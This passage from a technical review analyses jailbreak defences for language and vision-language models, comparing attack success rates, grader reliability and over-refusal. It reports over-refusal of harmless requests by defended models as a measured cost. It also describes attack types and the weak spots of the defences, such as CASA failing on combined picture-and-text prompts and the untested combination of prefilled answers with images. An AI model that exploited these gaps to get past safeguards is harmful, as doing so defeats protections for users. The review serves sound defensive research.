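The original model writes the answer, and a lightly fine-tuned copy does the checking. Fine-tuning helps, but most of the signal is already present in the untuned model. Across three kinds of text jailbreak, Qwen2.5-7B gave safe outputs 90.3% of the time with an untuned checker and 93.1% with a tuned one. For Mistral-7B, which has weaker safety training, the figures were 87.4% and 97.8%.

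The measure depends heavily on wording. On harmful answers from the untuned Qwen model, $L$ averaged 0.58 for "illegal and unethical" and 4.39 for "not allowed and harmful", a phrase with much the same meaning. The SafeProbing paper treats the lower loss as a sign of better detection, but this comparison covers only harmful answers. Detection depends on the gap in loss between harmful and harmless answers, and a phrase could have a low loss simply because it is common.

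They did examine that gap for image attacks, using three untuned multimodal models. The next table gives the value that 90% of the attack answers stayed below and the value that 90% of the harmless ones stayed above. HADES is another set of image attacks.

| Model | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | HADES | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2.51 | 1.96 | 2.53 | 3.30 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.96 | 3.75 | 2.65 | 3.91 |
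| GLM-4V-9B | 1.75 | 4.30 | 2.98 | 4.91 |

For each model, some threshold would catch at least 90% of every attack set and flag at most 10% of the harmless answers, but it would have to be well above the 2 used for text. On Qwen2.5-VL, a threshold of 2 would miss more than 10% of the FigStep answers, and one high enough to catch 90% of them would be close to the harmless range. These results are distributions of losses, not attack success rates, and the test description does not identify the harmless inputs. The signal appears to transfer to image attacks, but it is still unknown how well the complete defence would work on them.

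### Early and late checks

An early check takes little computation but can use only the request, while a later one can also use what the model has written.

*TrajGuard* reports experiments on text models only, but they show why it can help to wait until the model starts writing before judging a request. At the end of the prompt, the hidden states for jailbreaks often overlapped with those for harmless requests, and they drifted toward the harmful region as the model wrote. TrajGuard tracks this drift in eight layers, smooths it over several tokens, and pauses the answer when the risk score stays high for three tokens in a row. A language model then reads the text and decides whether to stop. False alarms on harmless prompts rose by 18.4 percentage points without this second check and by 1.0 with it. This is a reason for caution about methods such as SafeSteer that act directly on a probe's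 score.

Zhao and colleagues' classifier, by contrast, did worse on later tokens than on the first. Zeng and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless outputs became harder to separate as answers went on. The type of attack may explain the difference. Many image-benchmark requests name the harmful subject in words written in the image, so the evidence may be strongest just after the model has processed the request. In the text jailbreaks, the harmful purpose stays hidden until the model starts to carry it out.

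Tests with adversarial noise give a more direct comparison for multimodal models. Tang and colleagues trained an ordinary soft prompt, placed before the input, on the same dataset as the Safety Reminder, which is inserted during the answer. On three sets of harmful requests, the two worked about equally well for LLaVA-1.5, with average attack success of 3.9% for the ordinary prompt and 3.2% for the reminder. With adversarial noise, 62% of attacks succeeded against the ordinary prompt and 3.6% against the reminder. For Qwen2-VL, the figures for noise were 53% and 7.9%. The reminder was also trained on half-written harmful answers, so placement is not the only difference, but the gap is large enough to make a strong case for intervening during the answer.

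A check can also come too late. When SafeProbing ran only once, after the answer was complete, Qwen2.5-7B's outputs were safe for 29%, 33% and 62% of prompts from three kinds of text jailbreak. With checks at 5% of tokens, the figures were 93%, 82% and 93%. The disclaimer fits best right after a harmful passage, and the signal weakens as the answer continues with other content. More frequent checks are less likely to miss a short passage. If each token has a 5% chance of being checked, a 30-token passage has a 21% chance of containing no check. At 20% per token, that chance falls to about 0.12%.

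By the time a late check stops an answer, the user has already seen part of it. TrajGuard stopped most kinds of attack after an average of 18 to 33 tokens, but the slowest kind took about 86, enough for several sentences. An operator can hold back each stretch of text until the next check has passed it, which adds a short delay. At the Safety Reminder's checking interval, the buffer would be 16 tokens. It can't recall a harmful passage that an earlier check let through.

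## How much do harmful answers fall, and how reliable are the figures?

Harmful answers fall substantially on published benchmarks. At best, CASA, Immune and SafeSteer each cut them by more than 90%, and SafeCoDe's failure rate was under 1% on one of its tests. But each method also has much weaker results that don't appear in the papers' abstracts, and scoring differs too much between the papers to rank their figures directly.

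### CASA against fine-tuning and circuit breakers

Kumar and colleagues compared CASA with the undefended model, ordinary safety fine-tuning and Circuit Breaker on both sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni. They tested each with and without the safety prompt.

The tests are fairly small. For text jailbreaks, the team put 176 plainly harmful questions into two templates that had worked well on several other language models. The audio test spells out the harmful words from the same 176 questions. The JailBreakV test uses a ready-made subset of 280 questions. The team also used a quarter of the questions in MM-SafetyBench. They give this as 400 questions in total, but the published percentages fit about 415 for each type of image.

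The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model failed to refuse, first without the safety prompt and then with it.

| Model and defence | Text jailbreaks | JailBreakV | MM-SafetyBench | Spelled-out audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, undefended | 42.3 / 39.8 | 36.8 / 23.6 | 37.7 / 25.8 | 81.3 / 67.6 |
| 3B, safety fine-tuning | 18.4 / 13.6 | 7.9 / 7.5 | 7.6 / 4.7 | 71.0 / 58.0 |
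| 3B, Circuit Breaker | 0.9 / 0.0 | 3.9 / 2.5 | 5.1 / 1.2 | 2.3 / 0.6 |
| 3B, CASA | 0.0 / 0.0 | 4.6 / 1.4 | 9.2 / 1.2 | 2.3 / 0.0 |
| 7B, undefended | 33.5 / 26.5 | 37.9 / 23.2 | 38.1 / 22.6 | 64.2 / 42.6 |
| 7B, safety fine-tuning | 0.0 / 0.0 | 7.5 / 1.8 | 8.8 / 2.7 | 25.0 / 6.3 |
| 7B, Circuit Breaker | 0.3 / 0.0 | 5.7 / 4.6 | 5.4 / 3.7 | 24.4 / 1.7 |
| 7B, CASA | 0.0 / 0.9 | 0.7 / 0.0 | 9.0 / 0.2 | 1.1 / 0.6 |

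CASA's clearest advantage is on spelled-out audio with the larger model. Without the safety prompt, CASA failed on 2 of the 176 questions, compared with 43 for Circuit Breaker and 44 for ordinary fine-tuning. The three defences differed little on simpler audio attacks. None failed on more than 1.7% of the questions when the harmful question was spoken aloud or typed next to a silent recording.

According to the abstract, CASA lowers the average attack success rate by more than 97%, but this overstates what CASA does alone. Without a safety prompt, the 3B model's attack success rate falls by 100%, 88%, 76% and 97% on the four tests, a mean of 90%, and the mean for the 7B model is 93%. When both CASA and the undefended model have the prompt, the mean reductions are 97% for the 3B model and 99% for the 7B model, so the claim is fair for CASA and the prompt together.

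Kumar and colleagues also write that CASA's failure rates are similar to or lower than Circuit Breaker's in every evaluation. "Similar" is a generous description of the MM-SafetyBench results without the prompt, where CASA failed on about 9% of requests and Circuit Breaker on about 5%. Over all four tests, the 3B model's average failure rate was 4.0% with CASA and 3.1% with Circuit Breaker. On the 7B model, CASA's average was much lower, at 2.7% against 9.0%, mostly because of the audio test.

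#### An error in the main table

The MM-SafetyBench figures for the fine-tuned 3B model in the table above differ from those in the paper's main results, which are 14.9% without the prompt and 12.3% with it. The paper's detailed breakdown shows that those two figures cover only one type of image, the generated picture combined with drawn text. The averages over all three image types are 7.6% without the prompt and 4.7% with it.

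Ordinary fine-tuning looks clearly worse than CASA's 9.2% if its figure is 14.9%, but slightly better if it is 7.6%, though that second gap is small enough to be chance. On the 7B model the two methods are level, at 8.8% and 9.0%. So without the safety prompt, CASA does no better than ordinary fine-tuning on this benchmark.

The breakdown also shows where CASA is weak. These are the failure rates for the 7B model without the safety prompt:

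| Defence | Plain text | Generated picture | Drawn text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 39.0% | 36.4% | 38.8% |
| Safety fine-tuning | 2.4% | 8.4% | 6.0% | 11.8% |
| Circuit Breaker | 4.3% | 8.4% | 3.4% | 4.3% |
| CASA | 0.2% | 5.3% | 2.7% | 19.0% |

CASA has the lowest rate in the first three columns but the highest of the three defences in the last. Each column covers about 415 questions, so CASA's 19.0% in the last column is about 79 failures, compared with 49 for fine-tuning and 18 for Circuit Breaker. The gap is too large to be chance. Oddly, CASA handles the same harmful words much better without a picture above them. The picture may dilute the evidence of harm when the attention module pools its score over the whole prompt, but the paper doesn't test that. Adding the safety prompt lowers the 19.0% to 0.2%, so the model can recognise these requests as harmful when prompted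 to look for harm.

### Which part of CASA does the work?

The ablation on the 3B model removes the attention module but keeps the label. The next table shows its results alongside the corrected figures for ordinary fine-tuning.

| 3B model | JailBreakV | MM-SafetyBench | Spelled-out audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 36.8% | 37.7% | 81.3% |
| Safety fine-tuning, no label | 7.9% | 7.6% | 71.0% |
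| Label only | 13.2% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Label only, with safety prompt | 8.2% | 18.3% | 60.2% |
| Label and attention module | 4.6% | 9.1% | 2.3% |

The label alone accounts for 24 of the 32 percentage points of CASA's improvement on JailBreakV, 11 of 29 on MM-SafetyBench and 19 of 79 on audio. The module accounts for the rest. On MM-SafetyBench, the label-only model fails more than three times as often as a model with ordinary fine-tuning. This may be because a wrong "safe" label commits the model to answering, while a model without labels can still end up refusing.

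The improvement came from a trained component that processes every token of the prompt. These results don't suggest that asking the model for a verdict is enough to make it use what it has already learned. A safety prompt is a request for the same judgment in words, and 60% of the audio attacks still worked even when it was combined with the label.

Kumar and colleagues did not test the module without the label. Such a test would leave the model's weights alone, train only the module, and return a fixed apology whenever the module's score passes 0.5. If this matched CASA, the 16,000 training pairs would add little beyond training a classifier. They ran their ablation only on the smaller model and give no usefulness scores for the version without the module, so it is also unclear whether the module causes more false alarms.

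### Prefilled answers

CASA's most striking result is on prefilled answers. Kumar and colleagues posed the 176 harmful questions as plain text and began each answer with a compliant opening of 2, 4, 9 or 12 tokens. CASA, without the safety prompt, failed on none of the questions at any length. Circuit Breaker failed on 1.7%, 38.1%, 50.6% and 13.6% respectively, and ordinary fine-tuning on between 16% and 67%.

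The design explains much of this. A supplied opening doesn't disguise the question, and the attention module reads the prompt, so CASA only has to recognise a plainly worded harmful request. It did that reliably in the other tests too, failing on 1.9% of MM-SafetyBench's plain-text questions with the 3B model and 0.2% with the 7B.

The paper doesn't specify whether the label comes before or after the attacker's words, which anyone rebuilding the defence would need to know. If the label comes first, the test shows that the model follows an unsafe label even when the next words contradict it. If the attacker's words come first, the test shows that the model can still stop after seeming to agree. The paper also doesn't test a prefilled answer combined with a picture or a recording. That would be harder to defend against, because CASA mislabels more requests that include pictures or recordings,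 and a wrong "safe" label followed by a compliant opening leaves little to stop the answer.

### Immune

The abstracts for Immune and SafeSteer give their reductions, 57.82% and up to 33.40%, in percentage points, while CASA's 97% is a relative reduction. This difference makes Immune and SafeSteer look far weaker than CASA. In Immune, Ghosal and colleagues reduced LLaVA-1.6's rate of harmful answers to text jailbreaks from 60.27% to 2.45%, a relative reduction of 96%. In SafeSteer, Zeng and colleagues reduced Qwen2.5-VL's rate on FigStep from 35.2% to 1.8%, a relative reduction of 95%.

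Immune's results on other models are weaker. The table shows attack success rates before and after the defence. The noise column uses the strongest attack setting, in which the attacker can change the pixels without limit.

| Model | Text jailbreaks | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | Adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 56.4% → 2.1% | 53.9% → 3.5% | 58.6% → 4.2% | 67.3% → 17.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 60.3% → 2.5% | 47.9% → 3.9% | 14.7% → 1.2% | 64.8% → 16.0% |
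| MiniGPT-4-7B | 67.2% → 18.3% | 23.0% → 11.0% | 12.0% → 4.4% | 61.2% → 23.0% |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 70.6% → 32.9% | 24.0% → 14.2% | 21.2% → 9.5% | 70.1% → 26.0% |
| Qwen-VL | 23.0% → 8.6% | – | 24.0% → 3.2% | 49.5% → 17.0% |

Immune blocks nearly all the text jailbreaks on LLaVA, but about a third still work on MiniGPT-4-13B. Jailbreaks built on logical argument are the worst case. They succeeded against the undefended 13B model 84% to 91% of the time, depending on the accompanying image, and 57% to 59% of the time with Immune. Ghosal and colleagues highlight Immune's 17.6-point lead on this model over AdaShield, a defence that adds a safety prompt. But CoCA did practically as well as Immune in their table, leaving 33.2% of attacks working compared with Immune's 32.9%.

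The reward model and settings were the same throughout, so the difference must come from the models being defended, although LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 both use language models from the Vicuna family. Immune can choose from only ten candidates, and refusal words may appear among them less often with MiniGPT-4 than with LLaVA once a jailbreak has started to work. Counting how often they appear for each model would show whether this is the case.

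Averages can also hide a category in which the defence doesn't help. On FigStep with LLaVA-1.6, Immune reduced the rate of harmful answers to zero, or kept it there, in nine of the ten categories. In the tenth, illegal activity, the rate was 11.7% before the defence and 12.0% after it.

### SafeSteer

Zeng and colleagues compared SafeSteer with three other defences. ECSO has the model check its own answer and, if the answer seems unsafe, replaces the image with a description. MLLM-Protector uses one trained model to detect harmful answers and another to rewrite them. MRD adds an analysis of the request's risks to the prompt.

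| Model and test | Undefended | ECSO | MLLM-Protector | MRD | SafeSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, FigStep | 42.8% | 25.4% | 34.4% | 40.2% | 23.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5, MM-SafetyBench | 37.6% | 26.6% | 35.2% | 38.3% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, FigStep | 35.2% | 25.4% | 14.6% | 49.6% | 1.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, MM-SafetyBench | 15.1% | 12.7% | 8.0% | 12.9% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-VL, FigStep | 12.6% | 13.2% | 11.2% | 6.6% | 0.6% |
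| Qwen3-VL, MM-SafetyBench | 2.7% | 2.9% | 1.3% | 2.4% | 0.7% |

The 33.4% figure is the drop from the undefended model in the third row only, though the paper's results section describes it as an average improvement over the baselines. Across the six rows, SafeSteer's mean drop is about 15 points. That average understates SafeSteer's effect on Qwen3-VL, where the undefended model already gave few harmful answers.

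FigStep is the better test of whether the probe generalises, because the probe's harmful training examples all came from MM-SafetyBench. The two Qwen models give harmful answers to only 9 and 3 of FigStep's 500 questions. LLaVA-1.5, whose own safety training is weak, still answers almost a quarter of them.

A third test, VLGuard, uses images that are themselves unsafe. The failure rate there fell from 15.4% to 8.6% for LLaVA-1.5, from 3.9% to 0.9% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 1.4% to 0.2% for Qwen3-VL.

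### SafeCoDe

On LLaVA-1.6, Liu and colleagues report attack success rates of 0.4% on FigStep (2 of 500 questions) and 1.5% on MSTS, a multimodal safety test suite from 2025. GPT-4o's verdict on each request guided the decoding, so these figures partly reflect how well GPT-4o spots an openly harmful question. The experiments with weaker judges covered only MSSBench and MOSSBench, so they don't show what the FigStep figure would be without GPT-4o.

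SafeCoDe mainly targets situational harm, where many more failures remain. The next table gives the share of MSSBench's dangerous scenes in which the model failed to refuse or warn.

| Model | Chat, undefended | Chat, SafeCoDe | Physical tasks, undefended | Physical tasks, SafeCoDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 97.5% | 69.9% | 99.0% | 27.8% |
| Idefics-9B | 94.5% | 68.4% | 97.1% | 40.0% |
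| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 92.7% | 86.4% | 85.5% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 87.2% | 63.0% | 88.9% | 64.4% |

The paper's overall accuracy scores, 62% to 74%, make the defence look more effective than it is because they include safe scenes, which the models nearly always handled correctly anyway. In chat, every defended model still complied with most of the dangerous requests. Qwen2.5-VL improved by only 6 points, although the same GPT-4o judge advised all four models. Adding a fixed amount to the logits of refusal words evidently affects some models much more than others.

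### Different definitions of a harmful answer

The attack success rates in these papers measure different things. Even "MM-SafetyBench" stands for three different tests.

| Method | Scenarios | Formats in the average | What counts as a success for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASA | All 13 | Generated picture, drawn text, both | An answer that Claude 3.7 judges unsafe |
| Immune | 6 | Generated picture, drawn text, both | Any of three answers that GPT-4 flags |
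| SafeSteer | 12 | Plain text, generated picture, drawn text | An answer of up to 128 tokens that fails the benchmark's own grading prompt |

SafeSteer's average leaves out the combined images, on which CASA did worst, and includes plain text, which most models handle best. The paper doesn't state this, but the reported averages for SafeSteer can be reproduced only this way. The evaluation also stops every answer at 128 tokens, so any harmful content that would have appeared later isn't counted.

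Immune's rule is stricter than CASA's, because it counts an attack as successful if any of three answers to the same request is harmful. The rate for a single answer must lie between a third of the published figure, if each successful attack produced only one harmful answer, and the full figure, if each produced three. Under CASA's rule, the 60.3% for undefended LLaVA-1.6 could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 60%, and the 2.5% with Immune anywhere from 0.8% to 2.5%.

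CASA's own definition of a harmful answer is unclear. The formula in the paper counts every answer that isn't a refusal, but under the grader's instructions, safe redirection and general ethical information count as safe. Any answer that shows an intention to break the rules counts as unsafe, even if it contains no usable information. This second rule probably raises the rates of harmful answers for undefended models, which more often start to comply and then break off.

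The choice of scenarios also affects the failure rates. Kumar and colleagues sampled from all 13, including the five mostly harmless ones on politics and advice, so some of the 9% of requests that CASA did not refuse may have been questions that should have been answered. A failure rate of 0.2% over all the scenarios may mean that the model also refuses people who ask about their health. A breakdown by scenario would show this, but the paper reports only the totals.

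Together, these differences have a large effect on the figures. With no defence, LLaVA-1.5 fails on 42.8% of FigStep in one paper and 58.6% in another. On MM-SafetyBench, the two figures are 37.6% and 53.9%. These gaps of about 16 points are larger than most of the gaps between rival defences, so comparisons within one paper are more reliable than comparisons across papers.

The gap between the papers' results for Immune and SafeSteer on LLaVA-1.5 is probably too large for differences in scoring to explain. Immune left 4.2% of FigStep's attacks working under the harsher scoring rule, while SafeSteer left 23.4% working under the more lenient one. This fits how the methods work, because Immune's reward model adds outside knowledge about harm, which a weakly trained model needs.

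### How far can the graders be trusted?

All of these rates come from language models that grade other models' answers. Kumar and colleagues checked their grader most carefully. They took 202 pairs of questions and answers, about half of them refusals according to Claude, and had three trained linguists rate each pair. The measure of agreement between Claude and the majority of the raters was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

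$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. They found a kappa of 0.79. In a sample split evenly between safe and unsafe, $p_e$ is about 0.5, so this corresponds to agreement on roughly 90% of the pairs.

The human raters agreed less with each other than Claude did with their majority vote. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure for several raters, was 0.60, below the 0.67 that Krippendorff suggested as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Kumar and colleagues attribute the higher agreement with Claude to the majority vote, which averages out individual lapses. This is plausible, but the raters' disagreement also means that some answers had no clear correct label for Claude to match.

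The claim that failures are near 0% can hold even with disagreement on 10% of cases. Suppose a grader misses 10% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of refusals. If the true failure rate is 40% for the undefended model and 2% for the defended one, the measured rates would be 36.6% and 2.8%. The measured cut would be 92% instead of 95%, so the broad result holds. However, the grader's mistakes could easily produce a difference between defences at 1% and 2%. CASA's many scores of exactly zero show that Claude hardly ever flagged its refusals as harmful, which is unsurprising if they are mostly short apologies.

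The check itself has two weaknesses. First, the team chose the grader and its instructions by comparing several combinations with human judgments. If the reported agreement was measured on those same judgments, it is somewhat too high. Second, all 202 pairs used the 176 plainly worded questions. The grading prompt has places for the question and the answer but not for a picture or a recording. When an attack hides the harmful word in a picture, the grader may see only a vague question and an answer to it, unless the team gave it the original wording. The paper doesn't specify whether they did.

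Immune picks words that its reward model scores highly. That reward model and Llama Guard 3, which graded the text jailbreak tests, are both versions of Llama 3.1. If they miss the same kinds of harmful answer, Immune will tend to steer towards those answers and the grader will pass them. Such a shared weakness can't explain the whole effect, because the image tests, which GPT-4 graded, also showed large reductions in harmful answers on LLaVA.

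### Small samples and shared questions

A result of zero failures in 176 attempts doesn't mean a failure rate of zero. If the true rate is $p$ and the questions are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{176}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/176} \approx 1.7\%$$

so a true rate of up to about 1.7% remains compatible with the result. By the same reasoning, CASA's 4 failures in 176 on the audio test fit any true rate from about 0.6% to 5.7%. Small differences in the tables deserve little attention. On JailBreakV, CASA's 4.6% and Circuit Breaker's 3.9% for the 3B model are 13 and 11 failures. On text jailbreaks, the safety prompt seems to make CASA worse on the 7B model, raising failures from 0% to 0.9%, but that is 3 replies in 352.

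The four prefilled-answer results repeat the same 176 questions, so they don't amount to 704 independent trials. The text jailbreaks and the audio test also draw on those questions, so much of the evidence for CASA depends on one short list. The 1.7% limit applies only to requests like those on that list, not to attackers who adapt to the defence.

The test questions may also overlap with the training data. CASA learned from 6,200 harmful questions that Kumar and colleagues collected from public sets such as HarmBench and JailbreakBench. Such sets often share questions, and the paper describes no step to remove training questions that also appear in the tests. If some do, CASA could recognise them from memory, and the drop in harmful answers from the undefended model would look too large. The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning would be less affected, assuming both models trained on the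 same questions. Circuit Breaker, which used its own data, would be at a disadvantage.

### Percentages that do not fit their test sets

Some of the published numbers are hard to reconcile with any simple count. In Immune's MM-SafetyBench results, all 24 undefended figures for the two LLaVA models in four of the six scenarios are just above a whole number, such as 30.03%, 67.04% and 72.07%. Shares of 100 questions would be exact whole numbers, and shares of most other totals would have more varied decimals. The main text contains no explanation, but each discrepancy is under a tenth of a point, too small to affect the large reductions.

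In SafeCoDe's main results, most percentages for MSSBench's physical tasks are multiples of one ninetieth, which suggests that Liu and colleagues used only about 90 of the 380 dangerous scenes and 90 of the 380 safe ones. The defended LLaVA-1.6 handled 72% of dangerous scenes correctly, but with so few scenes the true rate could be anywhere from about 62% to 81%. The undefended figures for LLaVA-1.6, Qwen2.5-VL and Idefics don't fit a total of 90, so they may come from a different run or a different selection of scenes. That difference would not explain an improvement of 71 points, but it might explain a smaller one.

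### Rivals' methods in other hands

In all of these comparisons, the team proposing a new defence also ran the older ones, which it had less reason to tune than its own. Sometimes an older defence made attacks more successful. In the tests by Ghosal and colleagues, CoCA raised attack success on FigStep from 24% to 44% for Qwen-VL. In those by Zeng and colleagues, MRD raised it from 35% to 50% for Qwen2.5-VL. These defences may backfire on models their designers never tried, but poor settings could also explain the increases.

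The most direct test of a decoding method by another team is Liu and colleagues' test of Immune. Their version of Immune scored between 49.5% and 57.4% on MSSBench, depending on the model, where guessing would score about 50%. SafeCoDe scored between 62.2% and 74.1%. But their paper describes its version of Immune in two contradictory ways, and neither description matches the published method.

The original might well do badly here too, because its reward model doesn't take the image as input. Testing this would require a run with the original reward model, ten candidates per token and α = 1.

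## What does it cost in helpfulness?

A defence can make a model less helpful by causing it to refuse harmless requests or give worse answers to the requests it accepts. SafeCoDe and SafeSteer each reduced wrongful refusals on one test set, although SafeCoDe increased them for some models on another. Their effect on answer quality is harder to judge, because some scores seem to depend more on the test setup than on the defence. CASA's rate of wrongful refusals is unknown, because Kumar and colleagues did not test it on harmless requests that look harmful.

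### Refusing more of everything

A model that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer, so a low attack success rate doesn't show that a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two effects of defences. A "safety shift" makes the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. "Harmfulness discrimination" widens the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, because the model refuses more of the harmful ones, fewer of the harmless ones, or both.

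To measure these effects, they asked LLaVA-1.5-13B whether it would comply with or refuse each request, and calculated a refusal probability from the logits of the two permitted replies. They asked twice, with the options swapped, and averaged the results. If $p(x)$ is the probability of refusing request $x$ without a defence and $p_\delta(x)$ the probability with defence $\delta$, the two measures are

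$$\text{mean shift} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_\delta(x) - p(x)\right], \qquad \text{distance change} = D(P^\delta_{harmless}, P^\delta_{harmful}) - D(P_{harmless}, P_{harmful})$$

The mean shift is calculated separately for harmful and harmless requests. $D$ measures the distance between two distributions of refusal probabilities. Safety prompts, fine-tuning and SafeDecoding mostly produced a shift. Methods that rewrite the request, for example by adding the model's own caption of the picture, mostly improved discrimination.

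A model's answers about its own behaviour only roughly predict that behaviour. Across defences, success rates in this exercise had a rank correlation of 0.59 with those in ordinary generation. Long and colleagues therefore also counted refusals in generated answers. The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's results on 240 harmless requests from MOSSBench and a contrast set of 196 clearly harmful ones.

| Defence | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
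|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 3% |
| SafeDecoding | 31% | 6% |
| Safety fine-tuning | 50% | 12% |
| Caption added to the request | 21% | 2% |

The two effects are easier to tell apart when refusal rates are converted to odds. SafeDecoding multiplied the odds of refusal by about 2.8 for harmful requests and 2.1 for harmless ones, and fine-tuning multiplied them by about 6 and 4, so both mostly shifted the model towards refusing requests of either kind. Adding a caption raised the odds of refusal by about 60% for harmful requests and lowered them for harmless ones, although the drop for harmless requests, from 3% to 2%, is a difference of only two or three requests.

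Attack success rate alone can make a model look nearly perfect even when it fails to answer most harmless requests. A model fine-tuned on VLGuard's training data refused all the harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench but answered only 9% of the harmless ones. Adding 5,000 ordinary examples to the training data raised that figure to 43%, and the model still refused 97% of the harmful requests.

### How a defence can lower over-refusal

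Undefended models refuse some harmless requests because a word or an object looks alarming, and better information about the request can correct this. SafeCoDe supplies it in two ways. Its contrast between the real picture and the noised one weakens refusals that the real picture doesn't support, and its verdict of "safe" lowers the logits of refusal words. Liu and colleagues also tested each part alone. These are the refusal rates on MOSSBench:

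| Model | Undefended | Verdict only | Contrast only | Full SafeCoDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 7.33% | 11.33% | 7.61% | 6.00% |
| Idefics-9B | 18.33% | 15.03% | 13.67% | 8.67% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.02% | 4.33% | 3.83% | 3.67% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 23.67% | 10.69% | 6.67% | 6.33% |

With the defence, Qwen3-VL-32B refused 19 of the benchmark's 300 requests, down from 71. LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL each refused about four fewer, which could be chance. These two models had few mistaken refusals for the defence to remove. With the verdict alone, LLaVA-1.6 refused more harmless requests than it did undefended, presumably because the judge's false alarms added more refusals than its correct verdicts removed.

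Unlike MOSSBench's requests, MSSBench's safe scenes contain little that would trigger an unnecessary refusal. The next table covers the chat half of MSSBench, and its figures for dangerous scenes include warnings as well as refusals.

| Model | Refusals in dangerous scenes | Odds multiplied by | Refusals in safe scenes | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 2.5% → 30.1% | 17 | 0.5% → 2.7% | 5.5 |
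| Idefics-9B | 5.5% → 31.6% | 7.9 | 3.0% → 13.6% | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7.3% → 13.6% | 2.0 | 5.8% → 3.5% | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 12.8% → 37.0% | 4.0 | 4.8% → 6.0% | 1.3 |

In all four models, the odds of refusal rose more for dangerous scenes than for safe ones, so SafeCoDe improves discrimination between them. For Idefics, though, much of the effect is a general increase in refusals. The defended model refused safe-scene requests more than four times as often, even though its refusals on MOSSBench fell by half. An operator who looked only at MOSSBench would conclude that the defence had made Idefics more willing to help.

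Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on safety data derived from MM-SafetyBench. Its accuracy on MSSBench improved, but it refused more of MOSSBench's harmless requests. SafeCoDe improved both results on the same model.

SafeSteer also reduced refusals of VLGuard's harmless requests. Zeng and colleagues report that the refusal rate fell from 21.33% to 15.41% for Qwen2.5-VL, from 22.22% to 11.29% for Qwen3-VL and from 15.77% to 13.98% for LLaVA-1.5. These percentages fit a set of 558 requests, so the models refused 33, 61 and 10 fewer requests, respectively. The LLaVA-1.5 drop could easily be due to chance.

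SafeSteer has no step that lowers the ranking of refusal words after a harmless request. But because its re-ranking doesn't use the model's own probabilities, another word on the shortlist can easily replace "Sorry" even when the model gave "Sorry" a high probability. Some of the measured drop in refusals may also come from refusals worded in ways that the phrase matching missed. Reading a sample of the replies would show how many are real answers.

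### Harmless requests that look harmful

CASA's training data gives some reason to expect over-refusal. Its harmless questions came from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and Kumar and colleagues don't mention adding any that sound dangerous. Alarming vocabulary alone might therefore be enough to tell most of the harmful questions from the harmless ones. In the refusal-token experiments by Jain and colleagues, leaving borderline harmless examples out of the training data more than doubled wrongful refusals.

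If a parent photographs a bottle of pills and asks how many would be dangerous for a child, CASA's attention module could easily score the request as harmful, and the parent would get a one-sentence apology instead of an answer. Kumar and colleagues study only explicitly malicious requests and report no refusal rate for harmless ones. Testing CASA on MOSSBench or XSTest would measure that rate.

Liu and colleagues concede that SafeCoDe can produce terse, template-like refusals in controversial or dual-use cases, even when refusing is right. Giving a reason or a safer alternative would make a mistaken refusal less of a problem for the user.

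### Why a small false-alarm rate matters

Most people who use a chatbot aren't trying to cause harm, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more wrong refusals than right ones. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, and that a defence catches 98% of those and wrongly refuses 1% of the rest. It makes 98 correct refusals and 999 wrong ones, so only 9% of its refusals are correct. In general, if a share $\pi$ of requests is harmful, the defence catches a share $r$ of them and wrongly refuses a share $f$ of harmless ones, the share of correct refusals is

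$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

In this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the refusals to be correct. The balance between correct and wrong refusals depends heavily on who uses the system. If 10% of requests were harmful, the same defence would make 9,800 correct refusals and 900 wrong ones.

Suppose a stricter setting catches all 100 harmful requests but doubles the false-alarm rate to 2%. It prevents two more harmful answers and wrongly refuses 999 more harmless requests. That tradeoff may be worth it for questions about weapons, but probably not for rude jokes.

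MOSSBench's refusal rates shouldn't go into this formula unadjusted, because its requests are unusually likely to provoke a refusal. If 1% of harmless requests resembled them, SafeCoDe would prevent about 170 wrong refusals per 100,000 harmless requests to Qwen3-VL-32B. If the other 99% resembled MSSBench's safe scenes, where the refusal rate rose from 4.75% to 6.02%, SafeCoDe would add about 1,260. That rise is small enough that it could be due to chance, so SafeCoDe may not increase refusals on ordinary requests at all. Still, a small increase on ordinary requests can outweigh a large reduction on difficult ones.

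Small test sets can't detect changes of this size. If a model answers all of 100 harmless questions, its true refusal rate on such questions could still be as high as 3%. A tester would need about 3,000 harmless questions with no refusals to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

### Worse answers to accepted requests

Decoding defences change the words of an answer, so they can make it worse even when the model doesn't refuse. The most direct figures come from MM-Vet, a set of 218 open questions about images. Zeng and colleagues ran the SafeSteer tests, and Long and colleagues ran SafeDecoding, a defence built for text, on multimodal models.

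| Defence and model | Undefended score | Defended score |
|---|---|---|
| SafeSteer, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 31.0 | 27.6 |
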